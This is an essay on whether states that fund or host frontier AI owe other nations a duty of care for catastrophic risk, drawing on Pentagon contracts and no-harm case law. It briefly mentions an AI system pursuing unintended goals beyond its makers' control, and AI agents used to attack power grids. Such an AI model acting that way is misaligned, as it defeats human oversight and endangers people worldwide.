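# What a State Owes Other Nations for Catastrophic Risk from the AI It Funds

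## How governments fund frontier AI, and who abroad is exposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies, largely in the United States and China, do most of that work, and private investors and customers pay for most of it. Governments pay for part of it by buying models, commissioning new versions, and giving grants and computing time. Some also hold shares in the developers through state investment funds. If a frontier model helped someone design and release a new virus, the disease would spread beyond the developer's country and the countries that had helped to pay. What a government that funds such work owes people abroad is a question of both international law and political philosophy.

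A *host state* has a frontier developer working in its territory or under its jurisdiction (lawyers also call it the "state of origin"). A *funding state* pays for frontier AI through purchases, subsidies, grants or investment, whether or not it is also the host. An *exposed state* has people or territory that could be harmed by AI it neither hosts nor funds.

A state holds these roles in relation to a particular developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco, according to the prospectus for its public share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The United States is therefore its host state and, through government contracts, has also been one of its funding states. Singapore's state investor put money into the company, so Singapore is a funding state but not a host. Kenya, for example, is neither. For a Chinese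 developer such as DeepSeek, the United States would be an exposed state.

### What governments pay for

Military contracts are the best-documented payments. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The official announcements gave few details, but more came out in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes a much closer relationship than that of buyer and seller. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics and intelligence to combat. All four agreements provide for the company and the department to share information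 with each other. The prototypes later became the basis of the AI tools that the department runs on its classified networks.

So the department was paying for development. A ministry that buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions for its staff also pays for frontier AI, but it accepts the product as it is.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents contains a clause asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a military request. Developers train models to refuse some requests as a safeguard, so under this clause the Pentagon would have been paying for a weaker safeguard. Whether OpenAI accepted the clause is disputed. OpenAI agrees that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, but says that it rejected the wording and that the executed contract does not contain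 it. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation some hours later.

Governments can also stop funding a developer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).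 A government that stops paying a developer still has its duties as host, and the United States remains Anthropic's host state however the case ends.

The four agreements are small compared with all federal spending on AI. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that the government had committed $7.2 billion to federal AI contracts in 2026. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, roughly what the government would pay if every contract reached its ceiling. The Department of Defense holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 per cent of their potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The number of such Defense contracts has grown quickly, from 254 in 2022 to 657 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*

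These totals cover much more than frontier AI. As IBM notes, 98 per cent of the money falls under two industry headings, "professional, scientific and technical services" and "information", which include consultants and software firms of every kind. The four frontier agreements are worth at most $800 million in total, less than 1 per cent of the $91.8 billion.

States also build computers for AI or lend time on them. Since January 2024 the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers computing time. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, for training very large models. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion) in January 2025. A university group is unlikely to train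 a frontier model with its share of a public computer's time, but a gigafactory is meant for that purpose, and the states behind one would be both its hosts and its funders.

States also fund AI developers by buying shares, sometimes through a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns. Temasek, which belongs to the government of Singapore, was among the investors that Anthropic listed for its $30 billion funding round of early 2026. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, was one of the first equity funders of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. A developer can spend this money on whatever it builds next, so it is less restricted than a contract payment. The shares may also give the state little control. Under Anthropic's planned share structure, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes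 on most matters, and a separate trust will generally elect a majority of the directors, so an outside investor, state or private, will have little power to order a safety measure.

### How much of the developers' income comes from governments

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises statements that Anthropic executives made in federal court in March 2026. The executives said the company had expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, with more than $150 million of recurring revenue tied to existing and expected Defense contracts.

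The half a billion dollars forecast from the public sector seems to be a few per cent of Anthropic's revenue at most. At the time of its funding round, the company reported revenue at a yearly pace of $14 billion, and half a billion is a little under 4 per cent of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and half a billion is less than 1 per cent of that figure annualised. Neither share is exact, because the public-sector forecast was made before the courts had ruled and the company grew enormously between the funding round and the third quarter.

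The government's influence over Anthropic extended beyond its own purchases. The company's finance chief told the court that the blacklisting could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other firms that depend on the department might also stop using Claude.

The other three developers disclose less. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock listing, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that it has since delayed the listing to 2027. The public therefore has no breakdown of OpenAI's customers from that filing. Google belongs to Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. At its ceiling and spread over two years, the prototype agreement would add about 0.03 per cent a year to that revenue.

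xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose prospectus does state a government share, and a large one. US agencies supplied one-fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reported. The exact share was 20.9 per cent, down from 25.2 per cent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). It would be easy to quote this as the government's share of a frontier lab's income, and wrong. The work in question is mostly launches, crew and cargo flights and satellites. The whole AI segment brought in only $3.2 billion, a figure from Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), which is less than the roughly $3.9 billion that the government paid SpaceX for everything. Whether a state that buys rockets from a company that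 also builds frontier models is "funding frontier AI" is a borderline case. The term is used narrowly here, for payments towards AI itself, though money inside one company does move around.

### Catastrophic risk, and why most of those exposed live elsewhere

Catastrophic risk means a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as power, food supply or health care, up to human extinction. People who worry about such risk from AI usually think of two ways it could happen. A person or group could misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, or a system acting with little supervision could pursue something its makers did not intend, and they could fail to stop it in time. Anthropic warns investors of both in its prospectus, and Nolan quotes its phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that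 the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover the harm from such an incident. People disagree about how likely these scenarios are.

Harm of that kind can cross borders. An infectious disease follows airline routes, malicious code runs on any machine with the same flaw, and a copied model can run in any country that has the chips. There is no reason to expect the damage to concentrate where the developer has its offices, so exposure depends on where people live. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and more than 70 per cent live outside the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Some of those other countries fund frontier AI in a small way, and a few, like Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, do so through large investors. Most of the rest have no contract with any frontier developer, no shareholding in one and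 no jurisdiction over one. If their governments want more caution, they have to ask another government for it, and it matters a good deal whether that government owes it to them or would be doing them a favour.

### Four legal terms

No treaty sets out what a state owes others for catastrophic risk from AI, so much of the argument has to rest on *customary international law*, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Both conditions are necessary. For example, governments regularly send condolences after an earthquake, but this practice has not become a legal rule because nobody thinks the law requires it.

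*State responsibility* refers to the legal consequences that follow when a state breaches an international obligation. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under the articles, a state is responsible when an act or omission counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the breach, if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the injury.

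*Attribution* is the legal step of treating an act or omission as the state's own. The conduct of ministries, armies and regulators is attributed to the state, but a private company's conduct ordinarily is not, even when the company works in the state's territory. There are exceptions, chiefly for a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a developer releases a dangerous model and people abroad die, the release is the company's act, and an injured state would struggle to attribute it to the government. The injured state could argue instead that the government neglected its own duty to supervise the company. That neglect would be the government's omission, so the dispute would be about what the duty required rather than about attribution. Most of the case against host and funding states takes this second form.

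*Liability without fault* is a duty to pay for damage even where no obligation was breached. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch. States have accepted such duties by treaty in a few dangerous fields, but not in AI.

### The argument in five steps

The case that governments which pay for frontier AI are failing in a duty to the rest of the world depends on five claims:

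1. A state must take care that activities in its territory do not seriously harm other states.
2. That duty covers harm done by AI.
3. The risk from frontier AI is serious enough to trigger the duty now, before any catastrophe has happened.
4. Paying for frontier AI brings a state under the duty, or raises the level of care that it owes.
5. The care that funding states take at present falls short of that level.

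If the first three claims hold, a host state owes care even if it has never funded AI. The United States both hosts and funds AI, so claim 4 can only make its existing duty stricter. Singapore, in its dealings with Anthropic, has a duty only if claim 4 holds. Claim 5 concerns conduct, so a government could accept the first four claims and still reply that it already does enough.

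## The no-harm rule, from Trail Smelter to the 2025 climate opinion

Claim 1, the host state's duty of care towards other states, rests on the *no-harm rule*, which forbids a state to use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that injure other states. Arbitrators and judges developed the rule in a handful of cases over some eighty years; no treaty created it. Accounts of the rule usually start with Trail Smelter, a dispute about smoke.

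### Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, a private firm, smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the US border. Sulphur dioxide from its stacks drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Of all the cases on the no-harm rule, this one seems closest to a dispute over a frontier AI developer, because a private company did the harm and the injured state complained to the company's host state.

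In 1931 a joint US-Canadian boundary commission suggested that Canada pay $350,000. The two governments signed a convention in 1935 in which Canada agreed to pay that sum for all damage before 1932. They appointed three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, to decide whether the smelter had done damage since the start of 1932, what Canada should pay for it, whether the smelter must stop doing damage, and how it should operate in future.

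The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains both of the arbitrators' awards. In 1938 they awarded the United States $78,000 for damage up to October 1937, $16,000 of it for timberland and the rest for other land. They awarded nothing for livestock, for buildings in the nearby town of Northport, or for businesses whose customers had become poorer, a loss they considered too indirect.

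The tribunal put off the question of future operations so that two scientists could study the valley's weather, which they did for three years with balloons and aircraft. Its final award, in March 1941, set hourly limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions that varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. For example, if one of the instruments along the valley, six miles below the smelter, measured 0.3 parts per million or more of the gas for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, with an unfavourable wind, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the fumes, the smelter had to shut down until the readings fell.

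The arbitrators based all this on a general principle that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The principle applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Both limits come from US Supreme Court decisions on pollution between American states, which the arbitrators followed because they knew of no international ruling on air or water pollution.

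The second limit makes the case hard to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. The arbitrators had years of scorched crops to examine. Nobody can produce clear and convincing evidence of a future injury, but there can be evidence of a risk, and the later cases focus increasingly on risk.

Canada's consent also weakens the precedent, some parts more than others. The arbitrators noted that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage in the convention, so they never had to decide whether it would have owed the $78,000 without one. When the United States claimed separate damages for the violation of its sovereignty, they declined to rule on whether a violation had occurred "independently of the Convention". They also held that Canada's side must pay for any future damage even if the smelter obeyed every limit, which comes close to liability without fault. But the two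 governments had chosen to ask them that question, and payment depended on a further agreement between the governments.

The duty to supervise the smelter has a firmer basis. Canada did not contest the general principle, and the arbitrators found that Canada had to bring the smelter's conduct into line with international law "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". They also wrote that Canada "is responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which sounds as if the company's acts were Canada's own. Under the modern rules on attribution they would not be, and a duty of supervision is the better reading. *Trail Smelter* therefore supports the claim that a host state must control a dangerous private business much more strongly than the claim that it must pay for whatever the business does.

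### Corfu Channel

The next case concerned naval mines rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946 four British warships were sailing north through the channel between Corfu and Albania when two of them, the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in a channel that the navy had earlier swept and believed safe.

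Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, let Yugoslavia lay them, or at least known about them. The International Court of Justice (1949) found no adequate proof of the first two allegations, and who laid the mines remained unknown.

On the third allegation against Albania, the judges held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps the victim from gathering evidence, they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

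The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel since May and had fired towards British cruisers. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night, and the observers saw and heard it clearly. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

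Albania knew about the mines, so it should have warned shipping. A look-out reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing. In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five and found that it owed compensation. Britain had claimed £875,000, and the Court left the amount for a later judgment.

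Albania was thus responsible for an omission. The judges gave three grounds for the duty to warn: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and the duty of every state not to "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Later courts have relied mostly on the third. It covers far more than the fumes in Trail Smelter, since the "rights of other states" could include almost anything that international law protects. The word "knowingly" narrows the duty, and a government that had never examined what its AI developers were building might argue that it did not know of the danger. But the Court has since held that due diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance", which weakens that defence.

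### From territory to the environment

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answers such requests with an *advisory opinion*, a statement of the law that is authoritative but not binding. Several states wanted the Court to refuse, and the United States called the question "vague and abstract". In the Court's *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires (avis consultatif)* (1996), the judges replied that an opinion is meant to give legal advice to the body that asks, so they did not need a concrete dispute. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that all but one of them voted to answer.

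One passage of the opinion became more important for pollution than for weapons. The Court wrote that all states must ensure that activities under their "jurisdiction and control" respect the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls, such as the high seas. It described this obligation as part of existing international law, but did not conclude that it outlawed nuclear weapons. The passage is broader than *Corfu Channel* because it can reach activities outside a state's own territory and protects places that belong to nobody, though it concerns only the environment.

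In 2010 the Court applied the duty in a case about two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the River Uruguay, its border with Argentina. One of them, the Orion mill, is among the largest in the world and had been running since November 2007 (Payne 2010). Under a 1975 treaty, each country had to notify a joint river commission before approving any project that might do significant damage to the other. Uruguay approved the mills in October 2003 and February 2005 without giving the commission the information it had requested, and sent Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards.

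Uruguay argued that the commission had heard about the plans from the companies. The International Court of Justice (2010) rejected this argument because the duty to inform belonged to the state. If host states owe similar notice about AI, a safety report on a developer's website would not count as notice from the government.

Uruguay had therefore breached its procedural duties. But it had not breached its substantive duties to protect the river from pollution, according to the press summary in the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the key finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to show due diligence. The Court treated its declaration of the procedural breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed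 open.

The Court also stated the rule as general customary law, which applies beyond the treaty. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory, or under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It is less clear whether custom also requires the kind of notice that Uruguay failed to give, since the Court was enforcing a treaty. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads the judgment as linking notice to the customary duty of due diligence. If he is right, a state could owe its neighbours a warning about a dangerous project even where no treaty requires one.

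### The climate opinion of July 2025

*Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills* each involved a single plant and an injured or worried neighbour across the border. Greenhouse gases come from every country and affect every country, so it was unclear whether the same duty applied to them. Law students in the Pacific campaigned to put the question to the Court, and the island state of Vanuatu took up their cause. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what obligations states have to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow when a state's acts or omissions have caused significant harm to it. The request specifically mentioned small island states and future generations.

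The Court replied on 23 July 2025, in an opinion reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Participants in the case generally agreed that customary international law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, but they disagreed on whether this duty covers the climate. Most said it does, because the underlying no-harm principle is general. Others argued that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, the only kind the Court had dealt with before, and that climate change differs in kind because it is a cumulative, global process.

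The judges sided with the majority. They quoted the 1996 passage about areas beyond national control and concluded that the duty "applies to global environmental concerns". This is a short argument for such a large conclusion, and the passage comes from an opinion on another subject. The inference is still natural. A duty to protect the high seas must extend beyond neighbours, and it is then hard to see why it should exclude harm merely because the harm spreads to everyone.

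An AI catastrophe would also be unlikely to stop at a neighbour's border, so this part of the opinion removes one objection a host state might have raised, that the duty covers only harm to neighbouring states. The state could still object that the duty protects only the environment, and answering that requires a separate argument.

The Court held that the customary duty exists alongside the climate treaties, so a state that stays out of the treaties still owes the duty and has to demonstrate that its policies satisfy it. The Court also recognized a second customary duty, to co-operate in protecting the environment, because separate national efforts may achieve little. Both holdings are relevant to catastrophic AI risk because claims about it also have to rely on custom.

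The judges called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", partly because the science has put the risk beyond dispute. The same standard therefore does not necessarily apply to every global danger. They also held that the duty applies even though many actors contribute to climate change in different ways, but this leaves open how a court would trace a particular injury to a particular state.

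### Three notions that courts run together

Lawyers use "no-harm rule", "duty of prevention" and "due diligence" almost interchangeably, and the Court has done much the same. In 2010 it wrote that the principle of prevention has its origins in due diligence, citing a page of *Corfu Channel*, its 1949 judgment about mines. In 2025 it cited the same page when it derived the duty of prevention from the no-harm principle, and then described prevention as an obligation to act with due diligence.

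The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles on state responsibility, is now working on due diligence. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow members in July that three notions need "careful disentanglement". He suggested that the general foundation would be the *no-harm rule*, under which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The *duty of prevention* would be the more detailed form of this rule in environmental law, which applies to a risk of significant harm and includes requirements such as an environmental impact assessment. *Due diligence* would be the standard of conduct by which a court judges whether a state has complied.

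The Trail smelter case illustrates the difference. Under the no-harm rule, Canada could not disclaim responsibility for smoke that drifted onto farms in Washington State. The duty of prevention would have required Canada to act once it saw a risk of significant damage, before any crops were harmed. Due diligence concerns whether Canada did enough, for instance by requiring recorders and limits on emissions.

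The separation matters for AI because a lawyer who treats the three as one environmental doctrine will conclude that none of them covers a model that helps start an epidemic. Under Oyarzábal's scheme the foundation is not specifically environmental, so the exposed state at least has a starting point for a claim. It would still have to show what prevention requires in a field where no court has worked out the details. Some states went further in the climate proceedings and argued that due diligence is an independent duty that has a lower threshold than "significant" harm and extends beyond the environment. Oyarzábal replies that the Commission would then have to explain how this fits with its own 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm.

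His scheme is one member's proposal, made at an early stage of the work, and the Commission has not adopted it. The older cases tie the duty to territory. He doubts that territory alone is a good guide for problems like cyberspace, but his scheme does not solve this. The problem matters greatly for a state such as Singapore, which has money in a frontier developer but does not host it. In all the contested cases, the respondent was the state where the danger lay, and none of them held a state liable for funding something abroad.

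### What the rule does not require

A government can comply with the no-harm rule and still host dangerous industries. The Trail smelter and the Orion mill both kept operating. The Trail arbitrators wanted to prevent damage without unreasonably restricting the smelter's output, and they rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever the gas passed certain levels because it would have hampered the plant too much.

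A state also does not have to remove every risk. The United Nations text of the Trail awards includes a dispute between two Swiss cantons, Solothurn and Aargau, over a shooting range in Aargau that endangered land in Solothurn. The Swiss Federal Court first stopped the shooting. Aargau then planned safety improvements, but Solothurn objected that some danger would remain. The court allowed the shooting to resume once the work was complete, reasoning that demanding the removal of all danger went too far. It added that nobody could demand stricter precautions at a range near the border than at one in the middle of a canton.

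Under that ruling, a neighbour can demand no more care than a canton takes for its own people. This is a problem when a government takes too few precautions at home. If a host state let a developer release a dangerous model both at home and abroad, exposed states could demand nothing more under the Swiss test, because the host state's own people would be equally at risk.

The 2025 opinion confirms that prevention is a duty of conduct. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm, and it does not breach the duty just because the harm happens anyway. A state can also breach its obligations without proven unlawful harm. Uruguay breached its duty to give notice even though Argentina could not prove that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. So if an American model contributed to a pandemic, the deaths alone would not establish a breach by the United States. The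 injured states would have to identify a precaution that the government could reasonably have taken but did not.

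## Whether these duties reach harm done by AI

Claim 2 is that a state's duty of care towards other states covers harm done by AI. The decided cases concern smoke, mines, river pollution and greenhouse gases, and no international court has yet ruled on harm from AI. The first binding treaty on AI risks, a 2024 Council of Europe convention, is of little help. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it does not specifically address human extinction. A state exposed to the risk therefore has to argue from older rules. It could invoke the duty states owe one another, or the human rights of the people a catastrophe would kill.

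### The case for a general duty between states

*Corfu Channel* lists a state's duty not to "allow knowingly" harmful uses of its territory among "general and well-recognized principles", and the duty's wording is not limited to naval mines, ships or pollution.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply the duty directly to AI. They hold that international obligations mostly apply regardless of technology, so a state must not let its territory be used to injure others, whatever the tool. On their reading, the state must act against harm that it knows, or should know, comes from its territory. The harmful act does not have to be another state's breach of international law, and private actors may commit it. This last point matters most for frontier AI, because the developers are private companies and the people most likely to misuse a model are private individuals.

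Coco and Dias give the example of disinformation. Foreign governments and others have reportedly exploited the recommendation algorithms of social media platforms to spread falsehoods about elections and COVID-19 treatments. Coco and Dias link this disinformation to particular rights, such as the victim state's right to be free from intervention in its affairs. They need that link because the *Corfu Channel* duty protects states' rights and does not cover everything that makes a state worse off.

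Territorial inviolability is the obvious right to invoke for mass death. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber wrote that a state must protect, within its own territory, other states' right to "integrity and inviolability in peace and in war". If sulphur fumes over a few farms can infringe this right, a virus that kills a tenth of a country's people would seem to infringe it too.

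Other scholars have extended the rule to computer attacks and to disease. Walton's *Duties Owed* begins with the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The US government blamed North Korea, but it was unclear which rule of international law North Korea had broken, because the attack fell short of a use of force or an unlawful intervention. Walton proposes applying a customary duty to prevent and redress harm across borders. She argues that this duty has always covered more than environmental harm, and that states have invoked it over fallen space objects, misfired weapons and mines. The harm must be severe enough, and the activity must have caused it, but the causal link need not be physical.

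Her argument covers attacks that a state sponsors, so it does not show what a state owes when a private company causes the harm. She also thinks a state can be liable simply because the harm occurred, a view few states have accepted outside particular treaties. But her claim that the duty extends beyond pollution does not depend on that theory of liability.

Miller, in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, comes closer to the AI case. He argues that if a regulatory failure in China caused the COVID-19 pandemic, it could breach the principle that the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators applied. The conduct would be poor supervision, and the harm would be illness, death and economic loss. Miller asks only which rule would apply if someone established what happened in Wuhan, and does not try to establish it himself. He notes that other lawyers, including Sophie Capicchiano Young and Chimène Keitner, doubt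 that China could be liable.

No government took China to an international court over the pandemic, although the pandemic may have killed 20 million people and several governments were openly angry. This counts somewhat against Miller's reading of custom, but governments may have chosen not to sue only because they lacked proof or did not want to face the same rule after an outbreak of their own.

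### Where the duty may stop

In 2001 the International Law Commission completed its articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. Under their central rule, the host state "shall take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk (quoted in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a 2026 paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute). Under Article 1, the rules cover only activities that risk causing such harm "through their physical consequences".

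Harm in these articles means harm to people, property or the environment, so deaths abroad count even without environmental damage. The articles do restrict how the harm comes about, because the Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policy. Almost anything a large country does affects others in those ways. The commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which falls within the articles because it might explode, but not because someone might later use the weapons in a war. A host state could argue that the same reasoning applies to a frontier model, because the developer stores and sells a capability and someone else decides whether to use it in an attack.

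The articles never became a treaty, and their scope clause shows only what the drafters chose to cover, so the customary duty may be wider. But the articles are the Commission's most detailed statement of what prevention requires, and a state at risk has much less legal authority to rely on if its claim goes beyond them.

The 2025 climate opinion is limited too, because its duty of prevention concerns the environment. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, told European governments' legal advisers that the Court had largely approached due diligence from an environmental angle and had not settled its legal character. She also pointed to the Court's holding that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. If the duty covers AI at all, it will therefore still apply when the developers are private.

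A court would probably hesitate to extend the environmental duty to AI harm just because the harm threatens human health. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court did write that the environment includes "the very health of human beings", which an engineered virus certainly threatens. But on this reading nearly every danger to people becomes environmental, including war and bad medicine. The argument is also much weaker for a hospital that loses power because of malicious code.

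Cyberspace is the best test of whether states accept a general duty, because governments have debated the question there for more than a decade. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that no state should knowingly let anyone use its territory for computer operations that break international law. A second group added in 2021 that a state meets the knowledge requirement if it is aware of the activity or has been notified in good faith, and that it does not have to monitor everything on its networks. UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace, what conduct and knowledge it requires, and how serious the harm must be.

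Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence both a principle and an obligation. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule for cyberspace. This disagreement weakens the case that the duty covers harm done by AI. If every state already accepted a general duty covering all kinds of harm, it would be odd to negotiate a voluntary version for computers. Ridings is more hopeful and sees a revival of the *Corfu Channel* duty in many states' positions on cyberspace.

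Some lawyers deny that states have a general duty of due diligence. They regard due diligence as a standard that applies only to other obligations. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) describes a shift among scholars towards this understanding in recent decades. The Genocide Convention, for example, obliges states to prevent genocide, and due diligence determines how hard they must try. No treaty obliges states to prevent AI disasters, so on this view there is no obligation for the standard to apply to.

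Coco and Dias also call due diligence a standard that appears in a "patchwork" of separate obligations, but they count the *Corfu Channel* duty as a general obligation within that patchwork. The disagreement is therefore about whether a single sentence from 1949 created or recorded a duty that applies to every subject. The judges described the principle as general, which favours Coco and Dias. On the other side, the Court had two other grounds for its decision, and its later judgments on prevention have mostly concerned the environment. The wide reading seems better, but few governments have committed themselves to it outside cyberspace.

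### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

The Commission may eventually narrow this disagreement. In May 2025 it took up "due diligence in international law" as a topic and appointed Ridings special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports on a topic. Her proposal, *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings 2024), traced the duty to the idea that states must prevent activities in their territory from harming the "rights and interests" of other states. "Interests" is much broader than the "rights" of *Corfu Channel*. For instance, a country has an interest in its export markets but usually no right to keep them.

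In February 2026 Ridings lectured on whether the climate opinion had made possible a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had confined due diligence to a standard of conduct. The University of Cambridge (2026), which hosted the lecture, called this point "pivotal". Papadaki (2026) considers how the opinion has influenced the framing of two new Commission topics, so it may yet affect the law on dangers other than climate change.

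According to the International Law Commission's outline (2026), Ridings' first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the history of due diligence since the late nineteenth century, surveys the available material and identifies questions for later study. The Commission's members debated it in Geneva from 30 June to 6 July, and Ridings summed up the debate the next day (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). No draft rules on due diligence went to the drafting committee.

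Oyarzábal, who proposed separating the no-harm rule from due diligence, warned in the debate against treating environmental law as a template. Environmental lawyers have worked out due diligence in the most detail, but some of that detail may suit only their field. He wanted the Commission to compare fields first to find which elements they share. But the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, ended its own study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

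He also agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. He said that most states in the climate proceedings had associated it "in one manner or another" with primary obligations, which are the rules on what states must do rather than on what follows from a breach. That gives some support for a general duty, though his wording was qualified.

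The International Law Commission adopted its chapter on the topic on 28 July and issued its full report for the year on 14 September. Governments discussed the report in the General Assembly's legal committee from 26 to 28 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The topic remains at an early stage, and an exposed state could not yet cite a Commission text to show that the duty covers AI.

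### Four examples

How far the duty extends depends largely on the kind of harm. Suppose first that a frontier model in the United States helps a small group there make a virus, which spreads to Kenya. The deaths are harm under the 2001 articles, and a virus is physical, as smoke is. The articles would clearly cover a laboratory that handled the virus. It is less clear that they would cover the developer's activity, since it trained a model and sold access. The United States could compare the model to the weapons stockpile.

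Kenya would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, where Albania had a duty to warn ships about mines in its waters even though somebody had chosen to lay them. A human decision between the dangerous thing and the injury therefore does not end the host state's duty if the state knew enough to act.

The claim becomes harder if the group works in a third country and uses the model over the internet. The virus then never passes through the United States, and Kenya has to argue that answers from an American data centre are a use of American territory. This is plausible, because the 2021 UN experts referred to computer activity "from or through" a state's territory. If the group instead downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, only the model's training and publication take place in the United States.

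Suppose criminals use AI agents on servers in one country to shut down another country's electricity grid, and hospital patients die. The deaths and damaged equipment are physical, but only code crosses the border. This counts as harm through "physical consequences" if the phrase requires only a physical effect, but that is doubtful if it also requires a physical link all the way from the activity to the effect. The Commission's commentary gives more support to the stricter reading.

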